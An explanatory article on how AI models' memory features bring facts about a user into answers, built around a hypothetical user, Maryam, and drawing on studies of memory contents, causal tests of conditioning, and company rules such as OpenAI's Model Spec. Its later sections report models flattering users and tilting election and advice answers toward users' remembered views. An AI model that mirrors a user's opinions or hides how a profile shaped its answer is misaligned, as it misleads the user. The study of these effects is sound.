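# Which facts about a user should an AI assistant be permitted to use in its answers?

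## How facts about a user reach an assistant's answer

An AI assistant is a program that uses a large language model to answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. These programs at first began every conversation with no information from earlier ones, but they now have a memory, which carries information about a user from one conversation to later ones. Memory makes personalization possible, which means adapting an answer to the individual user instead of giving everyone the same one. Personalization relies on user attributes, which are facts such as a person's country of origin, education, first language, health or political views. These facts can make an answer fit the person who asked, but they can also make it less accurate, more condescending or more slanted, and people who build and study assistants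 disagree about which of them an assistant may use.

Maryam, a hypothetical user, was born in Iran, left school at fifteen and writes English as a second language. She mentioned Iran to her assistant when she wanted help with a letter to her mother, her schooling when she asked about evening classes, and her English in an apology for her spelling. She gave none of these facts as an instruction. Now she opens a new chat and asks how vaccines work, a question unrelated to any of them. Whether the facts still reach the model depends on how the company has built its product.

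### Routes into the model

The same model answers Maryam and everybody else, but the company's software gives it different text for each user. *It's (Getting) Personal* (Sampson and Bogen, 2025), a brief for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, describes the methods companies use, nearly all of which add text to the user's question before the model processes it. The exception is fine-tuning, in which a company trains the model itself further. Companies mostly do that for a trade or a group of customers and seldom for a single person.

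| Route | How the fact gets in | What could arrive about Maryam |
|---|---|---|
| Current message | She types it, now or earlier in the same chat | Her spelling and phrasing, even if she states nothing about herself |
| Custom instructions | She fills in a settings field, and the software adds it to her chats | "Use short sentences, English is my second language" |
| Saved memories | The system stores a short note, at her request or unasked | "User left school at fifteen" |
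| Summary of past chats | A background process condenses many conversations | A paragraph on her family, work and plans, with Iran in it |
| Account name | The software reads the name on the account | "Maryam", from which a model may guess a religion or a region |
| Location | It comes from account settings or from something she said | The city she lives in |
| Connected apps | The assistant looks through her email, calendar or photos | A booking for a flight to Tehran |

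Maryam stated some of this herself. The system has to guess the rest from names, spelling, topics or past chats, and these guesses are called inferred attributes. Sampson and Bogen describe a method called user modeling, which consists largely of such guesses. A second AI model reduces a person's behavior to a profile, sometimes a long string of numbers, and it can be hard to tell which characteristics the profile has captured.

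### How ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini build a memory

ChatGPT has had three memory systems in a little over two years. According to *Dreaming*, OpenAI's account of the newest one, the saved memories of April 2024 were notes that ChatGPT wrote during a conversation, usually on a strong cue such as an instruction to remember a trip. The notes became outdated, and whatever ChatGPT had not written down was lost. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, called dreaming, that picks out context from past chats without anyone asking it to. For a year this process only supplemented the notes. The version that OpenAI began to release in June 2026 replaces the notes. It synthesizes one body of memory from many conversations and revises it as time passes, so that "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over.

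Under the first system, Maryam's passing remark about leaving school at fifteen might or might not have led to a saved note. The new system can use that remark weeks later and combine it with the letter to her mother and the apology for her spelling.

OpenAI judges the system by three goals: ChatGPT should carry useful context forward, follow the user's preferences and constraints, and keep its information current. In the test for carrying context forward, the model is rewarded for recalling a fact about the user and applying it correctly. For example, a diver who asks what to buy for "my underwater photography setup" should get an answer that fits the camera she owns. These goals are sensible, but OpenAI doesn't list a goal of leaving out true, current facts that an answer doesn't need. A system could therefore do well on all three and still bring up Maryam's schooling when she asks about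 vaccines.

Before ChatGPT can use a fact about a user, the fact has to get into memory and the system has to select it for the question at hand. OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail as possible sources. ChatGPT may also use the name on the account where it seems relevant. The system looks for personal context when that is likely to improve a response. OpenAI gives Maryam a summary of her memory and often a list of sources under an answer, with controls over both, but it warns that the summary omits some details and that the list may not show every factor that shaped a response.

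Claude works from separate notes. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* says that Claude saves individual topics during a chat, whereas the older version summarized conversations afterwards. The larger difference is in what Claude leaves out of memory. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* says that Claude does not store subjects such as health, race, ethnicity, religious beliefs, politics and gender identity unless the user opts in, and that immigration status is among the subjects it never stores. Maryam's schooling and her second language are on neither list. Her birth in Iran is a borderline case, since a country of birth is not an ethnicity but comes close to revealing one. Leaving a fact out of memory doesn't erase it from the old chat, which users on paid plans can have Claude search.

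Google's assistant goes furthest in using information from outside the conversation. Google's optional *Personal Intelligence* setting lets Gemini draw on custom instructions, past chats and Google's own apps, though not in the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the United Kingdom or Nigeria. A Google help page from early 2026 lists Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Photos, YouTube and the user's saved activity in Search and Maps among the sources. The same page explains that a user who wants Gemini to forget something must disconnect the app and also delete the chats, because once a fact from an email has appeared in a conversation, Gemini can draw on that conversation too. Gemini began using past chats for free accounts in February 2026, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini app rolling out ‘Past Chats’ personalization to free users* (2026), and it can use an old conversation without the user referring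 to it. A summary that users can read and edit came only in November, and officially only for adults in the US on a paid plan, according to Keverenge's *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit* (2026).

### What memories contain

Companies' descriptions of their memory systems do not show what the systems store about real users. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses data from 80 ChatGPT users, most of them in Europe and the US, who requested it under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and donated it for research. Sixty-five of their accounts held memory entries, 2,050 in all. The entries come from the older saved-memory system, so they do not describe what ChatGPT synthesizes today.

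Dash and colleagues found that ChatGPT created 96% of the entries unprompted. They searched the message before each entry for words such as "remember", "store" or "forget", and found them in only 84 cases. A keyword search will miss requests in unusual words, but a second study found almost the same share. In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) examined 7,051 entries from 766 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They allowed for misspellings and for commands in Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu, and found no command behind 95% of the entries. Both results are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that saved memories had relied on strong cues.

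Dash and colleagues report that 28% of the entries contained personal data as the GDPR defines it. This number is less reliable than the first. The language model GPT-4o labeled the entries, and its labels matched the judgments of the two researchers who checked a sample of 100 only 74% of the time. The GDPR's definition also covers any information that relates to an identifiable person, so a lawyer could argue that every entry in a named account meets it. The 28% is probably best read as the share of entries that contained recognizably identifying information. Of these, 41% included a name and 40% included details of economic, social or cultural identity, a category that would include Maryam's schooling and origin. About 7% of all entries contained data in the GDPR's special categories, such as health, ethnic origin and religion, although OpenAI's stated policy was that ChatGPT should not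 save sensitive details unprompted.

Dash and colleagues found that 52% of entries held psychological insights. They used a scheme from developmental psychology that sorts mental states into categories such as emotions, desires, intentions and beliefs, and nearly three quarters of the psychological entries recorded a desire. The scheme counts "User wants to focus on improving self-regulation" as psychological, along with a note that someone fears failure in big career decisions. Many of the entries are closer to a to-do list than to a diagnosis. Still, advertisers' profiles mostly lacked this kind of information because they were built from clicks, whereas here the user had put it into words.

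Most entries stayed close to what people had written. When GPT-4o compared each entry with the user's full history, it rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. One person had asked for bands like Nirvana, and the entry read "User likes Nirvana." Similarly, a request from Maryam for Persian New Year recipes could become "User is Iranian." That would be true of Maryam, but if her Scottish neighbor made the same request before a dinner party, the entry would be false and look just as reliable in the memory.

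It is uncertain how far any of this applies to the 2026 system. Dash and colleagues taught open models to imitate ChatGPT's note-taking, then ran them on every message, including the many from which ChatGPT had saved nothing. The share of entries with sensitive content rose from 28% to between 32% and 35%. This hints at what a more thorough memory would gather, but it is only a simulation. Zaman and Hoque noticed that the data users can export from ChatGPT no longer seems to include memory entries, which will make a direct count harder than it was.

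### Having a fact and using it

A company can do four things with a fact about Maryam. It can collect the fact, keep it, use it in an answer, or disclose it to a third party. Each can happen without the others, though people often group them all under "privacy". If she turns ChatGPT's memory off, OpenAI still keeps her past chats but stops using them to personalize answers. In a temporary chat that she does not save, ChatGPT can use what she types in its replies but does not add it to memory. Disclosure can be easy to overlook. OpenAI notes that ChatGPT may include a remembered detail, such as the user's location or diet, in a web search, and if another company runs the search engine, that company receives the detail. Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* also distinguishes answering from training. Gemini refers to a user's photos and emails to produce a reply, but Google does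 not train the model on them directly.

The disagreement about personalization is about how an assistant uses facts about a person. A company could collect the three facts about Maryam with her consent, store them securely and share them with no one, and she might still get a less thorough explanation of vaccines than her neighbor. Rules about storage or sharing would not catch what Google calls "over-personalization", the use of facts about a person where they are irrelevant, intrusive or misleading. Google concedes that testing has not eliminated it.

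Use needs a definition that does not depend on what the answer mentions. An assistant can adjust its vocabulary to someone who left school at fifteen and never refer to school. The usual term for letting an attribute affect the answer is conditioning on it, and Jin, Heil and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Personalization in Language Models*, give it a causal form. Let B be the user's background and Y the model's answer. Then B has an effect on Y if there are two possible backgrounds, b₀ and b₁, such that

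P(Y | do(B = b₀)) ≠ P(Y | do(B = b₁))

P stands for the probability distribution over the answers that the model might give. The distribution matters because language models choose their words partly at random. Maryam could ask the same question about vaccines twice and get two different answers by chance. The word "do" comes from the mathematics of causation and means that the experimenter sets the user's background and changes nothing else. Comparing the answers that Iranian-born and Norwegian-born users receive would not isolate the effect of background, because the two groups may ask different questions.

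Someone with access to the text that the model receives can easily test whether it conditions on a stated attribute. They can copy the memory containing "born in Iran", change the copy to "born in Norway", and ask the model the vaccine question several hundred times with each version. If the two sets of answers vary in the same way, the model received the fact but did not condition on it. If they differ beyond chance, it did. Shorter sentences count as a difference just as much as a different medical claim does, and whether the difference is welcome is a moral question that Jin and colleagues take up separately. Finding no difference between Iran and Norway does not rule out conditioning on the user's background, because the definition requires only one pair of backgrounds that makes a difference. Comparing Iran with the United States might still reveal an effect, as might asking a different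 question.

### Why inferred attributes are harder to test

Jin and colleagues introduce their idea with the question "What color is a football?" The American spelling suggests that the writer is American and means a brown ball. A writer who spells the word "colour" is more likely to be British and to mean a black and white one. A model that did not take the writer's background into account would have to mention both balls. The one-letter difference in spelling changes the answer, even though the user has stated nothing about herself and the system has stored nothing.

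When a model guesses a user's background from the style of a question, the experimenter has no stated background to edit. Jin and colleagues thought that interpretability research, the study of models' inner workings, could not find the guess inside the model and change it directly, so they change the question instead, a method they call indirect intervention. They have GPT-4 rewrite a question from one group's style into another's while keeping its meaning, collect the tested model's answer to each version, and repeat this over many pairs. Free-text answers cannot be subtracted from one another, so they score how similar the two answers are and test whether the typical score falls below a threshold fixed in advance. On 1,650 questions with different answers in America and Britain, all seven models they tried, GPT-4 and six smaller open models from 2023, gave answers that depended on the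 question's spelling and vocabulary.

Jin and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in their method. They know which background they meant to suggest, but not which one the model inferred. If Maryam's phrasing leads a model to guess that she is a child, a test that compares native speakers with foreigners will miss part of the effect. They expect such mismatches to make the measured effect too small.

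A second difficulty, which bears directly on someone like Maryam, is that the method assumes style affects the answer only through a guess about the person. In another experiment, Jin and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite 518 essay prompts from English-language tests as a second-language speaker might put them, asked the models to write the essays, and graded the results with an automatic scorer. One rewritten prompt contains the phrase "Peopls are never satisfy with what they has", which is closer to caricature than to the English of most people who learned it as adults. If the resulting essay is worse, the model may have taken the writer for a foreigner and lowered its level, or it may have misread the prompt because of its errors, or copied them. An outside observer can't tell which happened.

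The results do little to settle the matter. Jin and colleagues conclude that only one model, Alpaca, wrote essays of differing quality for different kinds of English. But their table also shows significant differences between standard and second-language English for both versions of Vicuna, with p-values under 0.005 against a threshold of 0.017.

Deleting the saved note that English is her second language will help Maryam if the model is drawing on that note. But if the model is responding to her spelling, it will keep doing so even when the assistant's memory is empty, because her spelling is in every question she types.

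## The view that an assistant should use whatever improves the answer

Suppose Maryam's assistant takes her schooling into account when she asks how vaccines work. It explains what an antibody is before using the word, and it uses comparisons from the kitchen instead of the laboratory. Many people would see nothing wrong with that. A good teacher explains fractions differently to a child who has just missed a month of school, and a good doctor reads a patient's chart before answering a question about headaches. A doctor who refused to look at the chart because she thought every patient deserved the same answer would give worse care. On this view, an assistant should likewise use any fact about the user that improves its answer.

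On this view, an assistant should also leave out any fact about the user that would make the answer worse. One bad personalized answer therefore doesn't refute the view, because its supporters can say that the assistant should have ignored the fact it used. But they need evidence that assistants with more information about their users give better answers on the whole, and they need to say what "better" means when an answer pleases the user but misinforms her.

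### What memory adds to an answer

OpenAI argues for memory by comparing answers to the same question with and without it. Without memory, ChatGPT gives a diver who wants automatic flash exposure under water a checklist of six kinds of part, and she has to work out which brands fit together. With memory, it starts from her Sony camera, Nauticam housing and two makes of flash. It names one trigger to buy and warns her that probably no single trigger will give automatic exposure on both flashes. Similarly, a traveler with a few free days in Singapore gets the usual sights when ChatGPT has no memory of him or her. With memory, ChatGPT plans around wildlife photography, quiet dinners and strong air conditioning, and advises against the beach resort that the generic plan suggested.

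OpenAI also scored its 2024, 2025 and 2026 memory systems against its three goals. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* gives the numbers. On questions that need a remembered fact about the user, the success rate rose from 41.5% in 2024 to 67.9% in 2025 and 82.8% in 2026. On questions where a preference should constrain the answer, such as a vegetarian's request for meal ideas, it rose from 31.4% to 71.3%, though The Decoder does not give the starting year. The score for keeping information current rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1%.

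These gains are large, but they are measured against earlier memory systems. None of the scores compares an assistant that has a memory with one that has none, and none covers questions that call for no personal facts. The examples are also easy ones. A diver who writes "my setup" is asking ChatGPT to look up what she owns, and a diet or a travel date limits which answers are useful, which a person's birthplace or the age at which she left school seldom does.

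A remembered fact can also keep someone from harm. Suppose a woman tells her assistant in March that she takes the contraceptive pill, and in June asks whether the herbal remedy St John's wort helps with low mood. St John's wort can make the pill less reliable. A careful generic answer would mention this somewhere in a list of drug interactions, but an assistant that remembered she takes the pill could put it in the first line. Though she may regard her health as the most private thing in her account, this is the fact she would least want the assistant to ignore. Claude keeps health out of its memory unless the user opts in, so a user who never changes that setting may miss such a warning.

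### Three moral questions and three verdicts

Jin and colleagues, who devised the football test, also ask when a tailored answer is morally acceptable, taking one question from each of three traditions in moral philosophy. Consequentialists judge an act by its results, so they would ask whether the tailored answer does more good than the generic one, for whom, and over what period. Deontologists judge an act by duties and rules. Jin and colleagues treat this as a legal question and ask whether using the user's background for this purpose breaks any regulation, for instance on privacy or discrimination. Contractualists judge an act by what people could agree to, so they would ask whether a community that had discussed the practice would accept it, and whether users know about it and have consented.

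The view that an assistant should use whatever improves the answer relies on the first question. The other two act as limits, which a supporter of the view may well want to accept. The legal question is narrower than deontology, because a company can obey the law and still break a promise. In practice, users rarely give consent. Maryam, for example, mentioned her schooling because she wanted to find an evening class, and nobody asked her whether it should affect an answer about vaccines.

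Jin and colleagues judge three cases differently. They consider cultural adaptation good for the user, because an American who reads about a brown football and a Briton who reads about a black and white one are both satisfied. They consider educational disparity bad, because the benefit that counts in that case is the user's educational outcome, which suffers when a model writes a weaker essay for someone from a poorer background. Their verdict on the echo chamber is mixed, since an answer that goes along with a user's belief in misinformation satisfies the user but harms society.

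In the first two cases, the clue is how a person writes English, and using it helps in the football case but does harm in the essay case. This gives the view some support, since a simple list of permitted and forbidden attributes would get one of the two cases wrong. The echo chamber is harder for the view to handle, because if a company measures improvement by user satisfaction, agreeing with a false belief about vaccines counts as an improvement. This can harm the user as well as society, since a believer who acts on the answer may fall ill. The question about length of time matters here because the same answer can look good on the day and bad a year later.

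### Whether people find personalized answers better

If information about a person ever helps an assistant, it should help with advice about relationships. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. The researchers randomly divided them into three groups. For the control group, the chatbot started afresh each day. For the memory group, it received summaries of the earlier conversations. For the survey group, it received a description of the person, which the model Gemini 3.1 Pro had written from a long questionnaire on topics such as personality, life events and hobbies.

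Both personalized groups rated the chatbot as much better tailored to them than the control group did, by 0.67 and 0.79 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread, and researchers usually call a difference of 0.2 small and one of 0.8 large.) But they did not find the chatbot more useful, competent or appropriate than the control group did, and they felt no closer to it. Ratings of usefulness, competence and closeness rose at about the same rate in all three groups over the five days, so without a control group, a researcher could easily have mistaken the effect of familiarity for an effect of personalization.

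After the first session, both personalized groups were less inclined to take the advice than the control group, by 0.35 and 0.41 standard deviations. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may resent a chatbot that seems to know them too soon. That explanation fits the survey group but fits the memory group poorly, because on the first day the chatbot had nothing to remember, only instructions to personalize. They acknowledge that the wording of those instructions may have caused the difference.

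Memory may have changed what people did more than what they thought. Members of the memory group revealed more about themselves over time, although they did not describe their conversations as deeper. In a final task, which asked for new uses of a household object, they accepted more of the chatbot's plausible suggestions than the control group did, but no more of its impossible ones. Both results come from exploratory analyses that did not correct for the number of comparisons, so they may be due to chance. After five days, the control and memory groups felt less comfortable asking friends or experts for advice, but the survey group did not, which favors at least one kind of personalization.

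This is weaker evidence against the view than it may look. Akbulut and colleagues measured what people thought of the advice, but nobody assessed its quality. They had planned for 380 people in each group to detect a difference of 0.30 standard deviations, but ended with about 330, so they could have missed a smaller benefit. The chatbot also used only stated attributes. Still, participants could tell that the advice was tailored to them, and on average the tailoring did not make it seem more useful.

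In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) drew user attributes from real people's conversations, had five models write a generic and a personalized answer to the same prompt, and asked three annotators which one they preferred on a five-point scale. The set-up favored personalization, because the models received only attributes that a majority of the annotators had already marked as relevant. Even so, the annotators rated 54.6% of the personalized answers no better than the generic ones. The best models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored only slightly above the neutral midpoint. Two open models, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, wrote worse answers on average when they personalized.

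Zhang and colleagues then had the models judge the same pairs. Every model rated the personalized answers higher than people had, and even the best model's ratings correlated only modestly with the human ones, at about 0.37. Several open models gave higher ratings to answers that explicitly named an attribute, such as "Given your interest in machine learning", whereas this made little difference to the annotators. Models that often wrote such phrases also tended to rate them higher. A company that tunes its assistant with model judges could therefore see its scores rise steadily without users noticing any improvement.

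The annotators were not the users, however. A stranger can't tell whether a flash trigger fits the diver's camera, or whether she would rather the assistant had left her mother out of the answer. The three annotators agreed only loosely, and their ratings imply that a little under half of the personalized answers were better. Together with the Google DeepMind experiment, the result is evidence against the idea that personalization generally improves answers. It does not apply to the diver or the woman who takes the pill, because the right answer to each of their questions depends on a particular fact.

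### Drift toward what the user already believes

The main objection to the view is that personalization does harm, a more serious charge than that it often does no good. An assistant with a record of a user's opinions may start repeating them to her. This is a form of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy.

Early tests included the user's politics in the prompt. Lazovich gave ChatGPT-3.5 a user's political affiliation before asking factual questions about public figures, and left-leaning users tended to get more positive statements about left-leaning figures. Fortune (2025) reported on a larger study of election answers, in which statements such as "I am a Democrat" or "I am Hispanic" swayed the models to varying degrees. An assistant with memory may already have this information, so the user doesn't need to state it.

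The best evidence on real accounts is *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a study by Princeton University's Algorithms+Elections Project. The researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine in the last days before the November 2026 midterms. A browser extension submitted each question four times through the participant's own account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. The questions covered the Senate candidates' positions, the current administration, local election news and whom to vote for. Two AI models from different companies rated the slant of every answer from −3 (most Democratic) to +3 (most Republican). The models were not told which answers had used memory.

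The researchers asked twice in each setting to account for the variation in ChatGPT's answers. They took the average gap in slant between an answer with memory and one without, then subtracted the gap between two answers without memory. The difference was 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale. With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations toward the user's party.

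An average shift of a tenth of a point would go unnoticed in a single answer, but it can hide a few large shifts. A Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 with memory off and one rated −3 with memory on, which recommended the Democratic candidate. Only 2 of 576 voting-advice answers recommended a candidate outright. Both came with memory on, but this is weak evidence, since it would happen by chance one time in four. Most of the slant seems to have come from what the answers emphasized, as the researchers found no substantial differences in sources or tone. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Tameez, 2026), a short item for the journalism site Nieman Lab, quotes the finding that answers with memory were 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often.

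The Princeton figures are preliminary, and the researchers warn that they may change. A constant bias in the AI judges would not affect the comparison, because it would apply to both kinds of answer and cancel out. The audit may miss part of the effect of personalization, because the model can often still see the user's full name and rough location when memory is off.

In the audit's other published example, an Ohio Republican asked whom to vote for and said he cared most about drug prices. The judges rated his answer −1.5 with memory off and 0 with memory on, so the answer moved toward his party but also became balanced on their scale. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, found a similar complication with invented users. They gave ChatGPT either Republican or Democratic opinions on guns, abortion, diversity programs and vaccination, then asked eight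 questions on other subjects. Answers to the Republican user contained "economy" and "local" more often, and answers to the Democrat contained "democracy" and "global" more often. But the answers to a user with no stated opinions were closest to one set of the Democrat's answers.

An assistant that remembers nothing about its users can therefore still give them slanted answers. Supporters of personalization are right to point this out, but it is a limited defense. Journalists and researchers can find and criticize a slant that is the same for everyone, but only someone who compares accounts will see one that varies from user to user. Making that comparison for ChatGPT took a browser extension and 160 volunteers.

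The effects are larger for personal advice than for election questions. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, gave 38 American students a chatbot for two weeks of ordinary use, and each sent it about 90 queries. They then had five models respond to personal dilemmas, with and without a student's history, and another model judged whether the advice found any fault with the person asking. Adding a condensed profile of the user raised agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change.

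Some of the increase had nothing to do with the user. Llama 4 Scout became 15% more agreeable after reading synthetic conversations that contained no information about the user, so a long conversation can be enough to make some models more agreeable. Political explanations, by contrast, moved toward a student's views only when the model could infer them. Claude Sonnet 4 inferred them reasonably accurately for 45% of the students, and GPT 4.1 Mini for 71%. In those cases, the students' ratings of how far an explanation reflected their own views rose by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale.

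*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest effects. The researchers tested 13 models with profiles of ten attributes, including age, education, health and preferences, and with invented past conversations. Their sycophancy score runs from 0 to 100, with high scores for answers that stay neutral instead of moving toward the user's preferences. The average score fell from 87 with no user information to 25 with both the profile and the past conversations. When the researchers reversed the preference in the profile, 95% of the answers reversed too.

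Wang and colleagues also tested more directly whether user information improves answers. For open-ended requests for advice, they pooled the options a model had offered to 50 invented users and marked which would be useful to each user. Answers written without user information contained 81% of the useful options on average, compared with 40% for answers written with a profile and memories. The missing options would have suited the person asking, although a lower figure is not always a fault, since a good adviser also narrows the list. Which options were missing varied with attributes such as gender, age and physical health.

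The drift appears much larger here than in the Princeton audit, though the two studies use different scales, so their numbers can't be compared directly. Wang and colleagues describe their work as a stress test. Their profiles are complete, and they wrote the invented conversations to provoke drift, keeping them close to the subject of the question. A real account may hold mostly recipes and job applications when its owner asks about tariffs. The audit is the better guide to what ChatGPT users received in November 2026, while the stress test indicates what can happen when a memory contains a strong opinion on the subject of the question.

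In both the student study and the stress test, for most models, a short profile increased sycophancy more than past conversations did. The finding is uncomfortable for companies that have moved toward profiles, as OpenAI has with ChatGPT's newest memory.

### Whether the fault lies in how the facts are used

Supporters of the view can reply that drift is a fault in how models use facts, and that models should use them better. Some of the researchers who measured the drift make a similar argument. "There are many ways to personalize models without making them overly agreeable," Jain says in MIT EECS's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*. He and his colleagues suggest building models that pick out relevant details more reliably, adding warnings when an answer agrees too much, and letting users reduce personalization in long conversations.

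A doctor who knows that a patient distrusts vaccines will choose her words with care and leave more time for questions, but she will not give him different figures for the risks. By the same reasoning, an assistant could let a fact about the user shape its wording, its examples and the warnings it puts first, but not its claims. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), a test of sycophancy caused by memory, applies this distinction by testing whether an assistant can ignore a memory, limit its influence, update it or use it, as the case requires.

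Some memories need more care than others. *PersistBench* (2026) names three kinds that lead models to echo the user: strong beliefs, preferences tied to the user's identity, and claims to expertise. An assistant should use claims to expertise in some ways but not others. If a nurse asks about vaccines, the assistant can reasonably skip the basics, but it should not adopt her opinion on a point where she is wrong.

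The researchers gave GPT 5.1 the students' histories and profiles, as they did the other models, but it did not become significantly more agreeable. This suggests that models can make better use of such information. Memory therefore does not inevitably cause drift, at least for the kind of advice the researchers tested.

The obvious remedy is to tell a model to consider whether it needs the user's profile and memories before it answers, but this has only partly worked. When Wang and colleagues tried it on five models, it removed most of the needless references to the user. On a scale where 100 means no such references, Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 15.6 to 91. Sycophancy fell less. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score rose from 14.9 to 34, compared with 99.8 without user information. The answers also still left out most of the useful options that had been missing. GPT-5.4-mini included 45.4% of the useful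 options, up from 39.1%, compared with 86.5% without user information. A user who saw the revised answers could reasonably conclude that the assistant had stopped using her profile, even though the profile still affected the answers.

People will also disagree about what improves an answer, however good the models become. In one of the Princeton questions, the user says the cost of living is the main concern and asks whom to support in the Texas Senate race. An answer built around the cost of living does what the user asked, even if it ends up favoring one party. If ChatGPT also draws on what it remembers about the user's politics, one person will call the answer more helpful and another will call it more slanted. Jain and colleagues accept that deciding when mirroring becomes excessive requires a value judgment. Wang and colleagues likewise say that some of the behavior they count as a risk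 may be welcome in other settings. Adjusting the tone to a user's mood could comfort someone using a companion app but be out of place in an answer to a factual question.

To apply the rule "whatever improves the answer", someone must therefore first say what a good answer to a given kind of question contains. A good answer to the diver includes a trigger that fits her camera. A good answer about vaccines gives an accurate account of benefits and risks that the reader can follow. People disagree about what makes a good answer to a question about whom to vote for, and a company may do best not to use memory there. Sarah Cen, one of the researchers behind the election study that Fortune described, suggested avoiding personalized responses as one way to make political information fairer. Supporters of the view can consistently accept such an exception, provided that the answers are better without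 memory.

The reply is most convincing where the user would discover a mistake. If ChatGPT recommends the wrong trigger, the diver will find out when the flash fails to fire. The reply is much less convincing where the harm comes from what an answer emphasizes or omits, because the user sees only one version. If Maryam's assistant explains antibodies in plain words, she can judge whether that helped. If it also omits a rare side effect, on the assumption that someone who left school at fifteen would not follow the detail, she cannot know that her neighbor's answer included it.

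## The view that who is asking should not affect the answer

On this view, Maryam's assistant should give her and her neighbor the same account of how vaccines work. The way a vaccine works does not depend on where the person asking was born or how long she went to school, so neither fact is a reason to answer her differently. If both women got the same account, Maryam would not have to wonder which side effects the assistant had left out of hers. Some familiar practices follow the same principle. Examiners mark scripts that carry a number instead of a name, and the leaflet in a box of tablets lists the same side effects for every patient.

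The view covers questions that have the same right answer whoever asks them, such as how vaccines work. It does not cover "Which vaccines do I still need?", because countries vaccinate children against different diseases, and the right answer for someone who grew up in Iran may be wrong for someone who grew up in Norway. Where the user grew up is therefore part of that question. Supporters want the assistant to use facts about the user that are part of the question and ignore the rest, and most objections concern whether software can tell them apart.

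Strict supporters of this view would have an assistant give every user the same words. More moderate supporters would keep the claims and warnings the same but let the wording vary, so that one user could read about antibodies in plainer language than another. Some people who want assistants to use any fact about a user that improves the answer would accept this too, as long as the assistant could still change which warning comes first.

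The rule's main attraction is that people outside the company can check it. In the notation of Jin and colleagues, the strict version requires

P(Y | do(B = b₀)) = P(Y | do(B = b₁))

for every pair of backgrounds b₀ and b₁. A tester can check this by swapping "Iran" for "Norway" in the model's input, without having to decide what a good answer about vaccines contains, which is where the rule "whatever improves the answer" ran into trouble.

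The rule is also hard to abuse. Suppose a lender's assistant describes an expensive loan more favorably to people who left school early. Under the rule, that difference is itself a violation, so the lender can't defend it by arguing that these customers prefer a simple product, as it could if tailoring were allowed. Researchers call fairness toward the person using the assistant "first-person fairness", to distinguish it from fairness toward people a system makes decisions about, such as job applicants.

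### What OpenAI and Anthropic commit to

OpenAI's Model Spec is its published set of rules for how its models should behave. The February 2025 version had a rule headed "Uphold fairness". *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger Mowshowitz, lists it among the platform-level rules, which developers and users cannot override. It is unclear from the heading whether fairness means giving everyone the same answer.

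OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment for situations their instructions do not address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the values on which OpenAI now bases the guidance: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Equal treatment is not one of the five, but some of the new rules about memory come close to it.

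KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article on a German site for IT professionals, describes the Model Spec's rules on memory. A model "should not use or mention context merely because it is available". It should weigh the benefit of using a remembered fact against the risk that the fact is outdated or misread. It should also distinguish what the user said from what it inferred, and not treat a one-time request as a standing preference. An inferred preference may never override an explicit instruction from the same or a higher level. If Maryam wrote "ignore my background" in her settings, the model should therefore not override that with a guess about what she wants.

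OpenAI also sets a standard for the quality of personalized answers. As KIberblick paraphrases it, users should never have to wonder whether they would have received a better answer without personalization. This is a weaker demand than ignoring who is asking, because answers may differ as long as none is worse than the unpersonalized one.

On questions of opinion, the Spec comes closer to the view that who is asking should not affect the answer. Objectivity is the default, according to the Taiwanese news report *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理* (林, 2026). Users and developers may ask for a particular viewpoint, but the model should not choose one by guessing what the user would like. In the Princeton audit, ChatGPT recommended a candidate to the Michigan Democrat only when memory was on. If memory caused the difference, that user could fairly complain that ChatGPT had broken this rule.

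OpenAI acknowledges that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". *SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether models follow their developers' published rules, gives an earlier example. An April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, although OpenAI's rules prohibited sycophancy.

The rules may also be hard to apply. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance for difficult cases. He notes that a model should, where possible, work remembered information into its answer silently or naturally. This makes the prose smoother but the personalization harder to notice. The model should explain honestly how it used context if the user asks, but Maryam would have to suspect something before she asked.

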